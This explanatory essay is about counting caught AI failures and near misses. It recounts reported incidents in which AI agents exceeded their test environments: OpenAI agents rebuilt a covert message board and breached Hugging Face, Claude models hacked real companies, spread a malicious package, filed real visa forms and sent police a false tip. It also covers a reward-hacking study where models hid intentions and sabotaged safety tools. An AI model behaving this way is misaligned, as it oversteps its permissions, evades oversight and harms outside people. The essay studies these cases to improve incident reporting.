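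OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to an improvised message board that the agents were using to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation could continue. An outage on 4 July led to an investigation, which found that the agents had compromised an internal software repository. By 6 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had cleared the message board and fixed the flaw the agents had exploited. It believed the problem was solved and resumed training. Two days later the agents rebuilt the board by a different method, and then breached Hugging Face.

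Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. OpenAI made the connection only after contacting Hugging Face about credentials it had found in its own investigation.

The automatic detection tool worked on 27 June, but people judged the event less serious than it was. If they had stopped the evaluation, OpenAI would have recorded a caught failure, with a strange message board and no damage outside the company. It might never have learned what the agents would otherwise have done two weeks later. The decision to continue may have seemed more reasonable then than it does in hindsight, especially if the tool often raised alerts about harmless activity, as air traffic controllers' conflict alerts do.

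The breach also shows how little a legal count can include. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is unsurprising given the wording of SB 53, because breaking into another company's servers without injuring anyone does not fit the parts about death or injury, is far short of a catastrophe, and is not the same as deceiving the developer. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, so a researcher comparing official reports could count the breach in Europe but not in California.

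### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, the company found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

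All three took place in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In one case, across four runs, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

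The search took a day to find events that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises had known the connection was open. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Without the search, no victim would have complained and no journalist would have reported the events, so the public databases would have had nothing to record.

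The search also missed some runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January. The company discovered them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's September assessment describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

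| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems | January 2026 | August | Seven months |
| Three other Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Up to three months |
| OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face | July | July | One week |
| Claude sent a false tip to police | July | Late September | Two months |

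Four of Anthropic's incidents were discovered in July and August and none in the first half of the year, though the first of the four happened in January. The burst in discoveries came from OpenAI's disclosure and the search that followed, but on a graph of incidents by date of discovery it would look like a sudden deterioration.

Finding all four known incidents again is a good sign, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The capture–recapture method described earlier gives an estimate of four incidents, since both searches found the same four. But the method assumes that the two searches miss different things. Both relied on AI to read the transcripts, so both could easily have missed the same harmless-looking incident.

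Anthropic also changed its account of the causes. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is the effort to make models act as their developers intend. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in a biased way and behaved recklessly. A database that sorted incidents by cause would have had to reclassify all three, although the events themselves had not changed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, which few readers could have made for themselves. Nobody does this kind of reanalysis for brief incident reports, so the causes they give may be wrong.

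### Choosing a denominator

These cases come with something that most near-miss totals lack, which is a number of runs to divide by. The resulting rates differ enormously.

| Runs with an incident | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 141,006 evaluation runs in the July review | 1 in 23,501 |
| 7 | About 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 69 million |
| 9 | 43 runs in a British government test | About 1 in 5 |

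The wider search found one more incident than the first, but the rate is almost 3,000 times lower. Anthropic included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, which was sensible for finding incidents, but most of those transcripts offered little opportunity for one and so lowered the rate.

The last row comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of the 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this rate is roughly 11% to 35%.

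This is the most useful of the three rates for someone planning a similar test, because every run gave the model a real chance to misbehave. It would be a very poor estimate of the rate for ordinary customers, who don't usually tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack and whose use is subject to safeguards. The definitions also differ, because going beyond the scope of a test covers more than breaking into someone's systems.

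The numerator is almost as flexible. The July review's findings can be counted as three incidents, six runs, or at least 17 affected systems if every machine that ran the malicious package counts separately. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether a failure that recurs, or one that affects many people, is one incident or many. A developer could halve its total by grouping runs differently, without changing its models.

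### The false tip and the visa forms

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four categories of milder cases: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company considered the impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. The cases therefore don't contradict its September finding that there were no other incidents as severe, but a count with a lower severity threshold would have been higher.

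*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Depending on the definition, this counts as one failure, 20 control incidents or no harm.

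The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports the case that drew the most criticism. In July, a model that was testing interactions with randomly selected websites reached a page for information about unsolved killings and submitted an invented tip. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The authorities criticised the company for the two-month delay.

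Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a strict deadline that starts at detection would have shortened it by days at most. Delays like this also make recent months look safer than earlier ones. If developers typically need two months to find such events, a count made at the end of September will miss most of those from August and September. Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent cases of a disease and use past delays to correct for it. To allow the same correction, AI developers would need to publish the date of each event and the date they found it. Anthropic's disclosures let outsiders work out both dates for some cases.

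Counts of this kind of event may well fall in 2027, whether or not models behave better. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic has disconnected its internal evaluations from the live web. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. These changes improve safety by reducing exposure, since an agent without a connection can't, for example, send the police a false tip. A lower count therefore wouldn't show what the same models would do with a connection.

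### When monitors improve or weaken

Developers also began watching more closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a new classifier (a program that sorts events into categories) to catch agents that aggressively probe or escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent evaluations and found weaknesses in its test environments that models had used without compromising any outside system.

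Such a classifier stops some events before they become incidents, so the incident count falls. It also records attempts that nobody used to notice, so the near-miss count rises. Before August, if an agent probed its environment and gave up, the only record might have been a transcript nobody read.

If detection weakens, the number of attempts caught can fall while the number made rises. Suppose a developer's model makes 1,000 serious attempts in a year and monitors catch 60% of them. The next year, a more capable model makes 1,200 attempts, but the monitors catch only 40%. The count falls by a fifth, from 600 to 480, even though attempts rose by a fifth.

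Anthropic acknowledged in its September assessment that improving monitoring gets harder as models advance. If monitors fall behind, the number of uncaught failures could grow even while the count of caught ones stays steady.

Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of its earlier incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind reads a model's written reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident with the malicious package, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor classified the harm as unreal. They caught the other incidents, but the one they would have missed was the one that concerned Anthropic most. Three or four transcripts are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that monitors can miss serious cases.

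Replaying known incidents partly addresses the problem of unknown reporting intensity. If a developer ran the same set of past and invented failures through its monitors every quarter, it could see whether the share caught was rising or falling. The result would apply only to failures like those in the set. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release had never included an exercise like the ones that went wrong, which had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether they were simulated or real.

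### Proposals for near-miss reporting

High-risk industries formally use near misses to detect hazards, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. A GovAI brief by Zaheed Kara recommends that legally required reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief also calls for independent investigations of the serious ones, rules about what data developers must preserve, and checks that developers fix what went wrong.

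With these recommendations, Kara wants authorities to find out why systems fail and pass the lessons to other developers. The case for this kind of learning is strong, and it doesn't require an estimate of how many disasters a near miss represents. One report about an open internet connection in a test environment could have led other companies to check theirs, as OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to do. The July review is better evidence for sharing reports than any ratio of near misses to disasters would be.

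Hoefer argues that, over time, the records could show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which events look alarming but rarely progress toward harm. They could also give insurers a better idea of which controls reduce risk. Identifying recurring failures is realistic if companies use the same definitions. But reports alone can't establish which events rarely progress toward harm or which controls reduce risk, because a report of a caught failure doesn't show what would have happened if nothing had stopped it.

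The federal guidance is closer to GovAI's aims than to Hoefer's, though it includes some of the steps that measurement would need. It advises organisations to set clear criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and to test that their monitors work. However, it is voluntary and leaves the scoring system for future work, and if each company invents its own scale, nobody will be able to combine their totals.

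Sidhu and colleagues point out that a wider duty to report could burden both developers and the authorities, particularly if people have to read every report. With millions of flagged transcripts at a single company, a regulator that asked for every near miss would receive far more than its staff could examine. If it asked only for serious near misses, it would need a threshold, and developers would decide which cases met it.

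Developers also have reasons not to be candid. A detailed report may show what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer notes that this would be as useful to a plaintiff as to another safety team. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. They want to make reporting less burdensome and to manage conflicts of interest. GovAI suggests piloting a "safe harbor" that would give developers some protection if they report early and openly.

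This resembles the protection that American pilots get when they report to NASA, and it would probably distort the count similarly. Developers would have the most reason to report events that might expose them to a penalty, and the least reason to report events that nobody else could discover. If a state adopted both of GovAI's ideas in the same year, reports of near misses would rise sharply from almost nothing, even if its developers' agents behaved no differently than the year before.

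## Whether caught AI failures show harm averted

Some caught AI failures came so close to serious harm that stopping them very likely did some good. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. With that much access, an agent could probably have deleted users' data or tampered with models that other people download, so the danger is clear without Heinrich's ratio.

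A fix can also prevent more harm in software than on a factory floor. A new guard on a lathe protects only the people who use that lathe, but a developer that retrains a model or adds a filter changes every copy it runs. Suppose a coding agent has a flaw that makes it delete a user's files once in 100,000 tasks, and customers run five million tasks a month. If the developer catches the flaw once in testing and removes it before release, the fix prevents 50 losses a month. Adding up the probability that each caught event would have caused a loss would count at most one loss for that catch, because the sum omits the losses people prevented by learning from the event.

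This is the best argument for counting caught failures as evidence of harm averted, but it depends on how well the fix works. OpenAI's first fix for the agents' improvised message board lasted two days. Developers can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Even when a fix works, the number of catches doesn't show how much harm it averted. In the example, one catch averted 600 losses, but if customers ran only 5,000 tasks a month, the same catch would avert less than one loss a year.

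### Ratios that change with each model

A factory manager can expect next year's workplace to resemble this year's, but AI developers replace their models within months and keep giving them new tools. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety tests, shows how this can change failure rates. In tests where the evaluator had written the start of the model's response, Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. On another test, Mythos Preview's failure rate was 0.8%, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The first rate roughly halved, while the second fell by 97%. The two comparisons use different older models, so they don't match exactly, but a ratio between the two kinds of failure would not have carried over to the new model.

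The notes also give Anthropic's monitoring results. Mythos Preview got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single responses) and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. Both figures are upper limits, so they can't establish the ratio between the levels of a pyramid. Dividing one limit by the other gives 50 circumventions for every unauthorised transfer, but the true ratio could be 5 or 5,000.

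The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, which leaves the top of the pyramid empty. The same problem arises if a developer catches 10,000 serious failures and no catastrophe occurs. If three catastrophes were expected, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. The record would therefore be unlikely if the risk were much above one catastrophe per 3,300 caught failures, but it is consistent with any lower risk, including one in ten million. For the close encounters in Washington, a single collision gave a range of encounters per collision whose upper end was 220 times its lower end, and with no accidents such a range has no upper end.

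Even that weak limit applies only while the safeguards are working. Nuclear regulators also have very few accidents, so they estimate the risk from a model of the plant and failure rates for its pumps and generators. An AI model has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates.

A developer could still measure ratios for minor harms, such as the share of one agent's mistaken commands that delete something a user needed. That ratio might be useful until the next release, but it would apply only to deleted files.

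### A wrong form and a break-in

In 2026 one Claude model filed 20 real visa applications when its practice form failed to load, and others broke into real companies during hacking exercises. In each case, a model had a task in a test environment that was not what the evaluators intended, and it acted on a real system instead of stopping. Anthropic's explanation for the break-ins, that the models read the evidence in a biased way and behaved recklessly, could plausibly apply to the visa applications too.

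But "worked around an obstacle" is about as broad as "unsafe act", which covered more than nine in ten of Pennsylvania's injuries, fatal or not. The causes differ when described more narrowly. Evaluators had told the hacking models to attack a target, whereas nobody had asked the other model to attack anything. Cutting off the internet would have prevented both kinds of event. Better instructions about which company was the target might have prevented a break-in but would not have affected the visa forms.

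The best evidence for a common cause is an experiment described in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Anthropic published it in a November 2025 paper on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without really doing it. Besides cheating on tasks, an experimental model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to. So cheating on a coding task, which looks minor, can come from the same training as sabotage. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens in released models, or whether it had any part in the visa forms.

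The damage a mistake does depends on what the model can reach. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "action amplification" for the way small errors become consequential once a model can use tools. A chatbot that confuses two databases gives a wrong answer, but an agent with permission to delete may destroy the wrong database. The paper is a perspective and doesn't estimate how common this is, but the mechanism is plausible. It resembles the case of the two roofing firms, where falls with the same cause were harmless from bungalows and often fatal from tower blocks. A developer that gives its agents wider permissions can see more harm even if the agents make no more mistakes.

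A shared cause also doesn't guarantee that preventing the minor failures will prevent the serious ones. If a developer blocks its agents from the State Department's website, they will file no more false visa applications, but they will be just as inclined to work around the next obstacle.

### One flaw, thousands of events

Suppose a flaw makes a coding agent try to switch off its own activity log once in every 500 tasks, and a filter blocks each attempt. Over a million tasks, a safety report could count 2,000 caught failures where an engineer would count one bug.

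The 2,000 attempts give this model's underlying rate to within roughly 4%, about as precisely as 2,000 independent accidents would. But every copy of the model has the same flaw, so the attempts amount to only one observation of how often new models have such flaws. The next model might have no such flaw, or three, and the count would change to zero or 6,000. A developer could avoid much of the confusion by publishing both the number of distinct flaws and the number of tasks each one affected.

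A count can also be low because a detector was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where they rated or conversed with models, generating around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging, so reviewers received no flagged exchanges. If the filters would have flagged one exchange in 100,000, the record for that period was missing about 1,330 events. Switching the filters on would then have made misuse appear to rise suddenly.

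Disclosures also cluster in time. According to Axios, Meta and Anthropic both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems in tests before release. More capable models may well have contributed to this apparent outbreak of dangerous behaviour at three companies in one summer, but so did Anthropic's decision to search its old transcripts.

Kasneci and Kasneci are more worried about failures that look like ordinary work, such as a plausible summary with a wrong figure. They argue that the most serious ones also weaken people's ability to notice errors. A reviewer who has approved 500 good summaries probably reads the next one less carefully. If the reviewer then misses more errors, the number of caught errors falls, and the product appears to have improved.

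### From blocked requests to harm averted

Some caught failures could not have hurt anyone. An agent that tries to escape from a test machine with no outside connection cannot reach any other system, and another safeguard may stop an agent that does get a connection. Refusing a request for misuse may not prevent harm either, because the person can try another model, a search engine or a textbook.

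An invented example shows how much these doubts matter. A chatbot's filter blocks 10,000 requests in a year for apparent misuse, such as help with fraud or malicious software. Of these, 2% were real misuse and the rest came from students, novelists and security staff. Had the filter let the real misuse through, 5% of it would have led to harm. Half of the users had no substitute for the chatbot. Then

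harms averted = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5

The filter stopped 200 real attempts. Ten of them would have caused harm, and in five of those ten the user had no alternative source. Dividing by 330, as the factory manager does, would give 30 rather than five.

A developer would know the 10,000 exactly but would have little idea of the other three numbers. The table varies each of those three over a range that seems reasonable for this example, while keeping the other two at their original values.

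| Input | Original value | Range | Harms averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blocked requests that were real misuse | 2% | 0.5% to 8% | 1.25 to 20 |
| Share of real misuse that would have led to harm | 5% | 1% to 25% | 1 to 25 |
| Share of users with no substitute | 50% | 10% to 90% | 1 to 9 |
| All three together | | | 0.05 to 180 |

The extremes in the last row are unlikely because they require all three inputs to be at the same end of their ranges. If the inputs vary independently and each is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale, 90% of results fall between about 0.3 and 30. That is still a hundredfold spread for the same 10,000 blocked requests, from probably no harm averted to a substantial amount.

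The inputs may not be independent either. Suppose 20 of the 200 real attempts came from skilled attackers, who would have caused eight of the ten harms, and the other 180 came from amateurs, who would have caused two. If all 20 skilled attackers and 80 of the amateurs had a substitute, half of the users still had none, but they were all amateurs, and blocking them averted only about 1.1 harms. Multiplying the averages gave five because it ignored that the most dangerous users were also the most likely to have a substitute.

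A more sensitive filter would inflate the count further. If the developer lowers the threshold and the filter blocks 20,000 requests, including 220 real attempts, the number of blocks doubles while the harms averted rise from 5 to 5.5. The filter also refuses another 9,980 legitimate requests.

Some of the uncertainty is fairly easy to reduce. If reviewers read a random sample of 500 blocked requests and judge ten to be real misuse, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real misuse is about 1% to 3.6%. The developer could test for substitutes by putting the same requests to models that anyone can download. This would show whether another model could have helped, but not whether the user would have tried it. The chance that misuse leads to harm is the hardest to estimate, because the developer would have to find out what happened after similar requests got past the filter.

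A developer could run an experiment on minor failures by randomly assigning half of its low-risk agent tasks to a monitor that blocks actions and the other half to one that only records them, then comparing how many users in each group lost files. No responsible company would run such an experiment on requests for help making weapons.

### Driverless cars and direct comparison

Developers of driverless cars can sometimes skip these estimates, because car crashes are common and police have recorded them for decades. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crashes and mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes with the number that average local drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

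| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% (841 fewer) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% (357 fewer) |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% (55 fewer) |

These estimates of harm averted use no near misses and no severity ratio. For each outcome, Waymo estimated how many crashes with that outcome human drivers would have had over the same distance, then subtracted its own count. The estimate for human drivers is the weak point because it depends on the comparison group.

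Waymo's comparison group is all passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, including those with drunk, tired or distracted drivers. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to compare, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for time of day. The average driver is the right standard for estimating the effect on today's roads, though it may seem a low one. Waymo also cites a tougher comparison, with cars from recent model years, from a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than the overall population.

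Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction in serious injuries is even larger without any such correction, so the adjustment can't explain the whole result.

Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. A more specific concern is that empty cars have fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from every driverless operator and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Counting only occupied driverless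 cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates.

This doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's advantage disappears, because Jang measured how often a crash injures someone, while Waymo's figures also reflect how often its cars crash. As a rough check, scaling up Waymo's injury rate as if every car had been occupied lowers the reduction from 82% to 72%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes lowers it to 59%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags deployed also fell by 82%. That is a good answer, and the advantage looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

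Independent researchers found much the same. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) summarises its study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The researchers judged that people would normally have reported only 22% of 736 crashes in the federal reports to the police, so comparing the raw reports with police records would have made driverless cars look far more dangerous than they were. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because the other companies don't publish their driverless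 mileage.

Waymo's data also show that a fixed ratio can be badly wrong when applied to a different kind of driver. The human figures imply about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death. For Waymo the ratio is about 61 to 1. That is based on only three serious crashes, but the 95% confidence interval starts at about 21, still above the human ratio. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted ten serious ones. The mix of crashes also differs. Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's, because Waymo cut intersection crashes by 96% but rear-end crashes by only 48%.

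The figure of 841 also assumes that a human would otherwise have driven every Waymo mile. If half of those miles replaced train rides, or trips nobody would have made, the expected human crashes fall from 1,024 to 512 and the number averted falls to about 329. Waymo describes its service as comparable to ordinary ride-hailing, which suggests that many of its trips replace car trips, but the crash data can't show how many.

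Developers of AI agents could make similar comparisons for common harms that somebody records, such as deleted files or fraudulent payments, but they can't do so for catastrophes. Even Waymo, after 271 million miles, says it has not driven enough to publish a separate result for deaths.

### What developers would need to publish

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people often treat data collected for monitoring as if someone had designed it for comparing systems. They propose an "evaluation contract", which states what an evaluator wants to claim and what the data must contain to support it. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tried it on a real system. Applied to caught AI failures, it would require at least:

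- exposure, as the number of tasks or requests, broken down by the tools and permissions the model had;
- a detector that stays the same from year to year, or a new detector that the developer also runs on old logs;
- severity grades that follow a rule set before anyone looks at the cases;
- audits of a random sample of unflagged activity, to estimate how many events the detector missed;
- a stated path to harm for each serious case, including the safeguards that remained.

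Running a new detector on old logs can reverse a conclusion about whether failures are becoming more common. Suppose a developer catches 4,000 failures in ten million tasks one year and 9,000 in 20 million the next, after installing a better detector. The rate seems to have risen from 400 to 450 per million tasks. But when the developer runs the new detector on the first year's logs, it finds 6,000 failures, or 600 per million. Measured with the same detector, the rate fell by a quarter. This works only if the developer keeps its logs, and a detector that reads the model's written reasoning will be less useful if newer models write out less of their reasoning.

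The person describing an event can bias its severity grade. Jang had a Claude model read crash descriptions written by driverless car companies. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The model identified only seven of these from the text, although its instructions were to rely on the contact between the vehicles. Jang attributes this to the companies' framing. An AI developer could easily have the same problem if it has a model grade incidents from staff summaries, so the grader should work from the logs.

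Tracing the path from each failure to harm would distinguish cases that count equally in a total. The 20 incomplete visa applications would have caused harm only if an official had accepted a form with missing answers, which is very unlikely. An agent with full control of a production server could have caused harm with a single command. Analysts could estimate a range of probabilities for each path, as they do for nuclear plants, but for AI the ranges would often be so wide that only the ranking of cases would be useful.

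Developers hold nearly all of this information and have an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, and recommend outside audits and controlled access to data rather than excluding the company. They also advise deciding what to record before deployment, because a developer that never logged which permissions its agents had can't reconstruct their exposure later.
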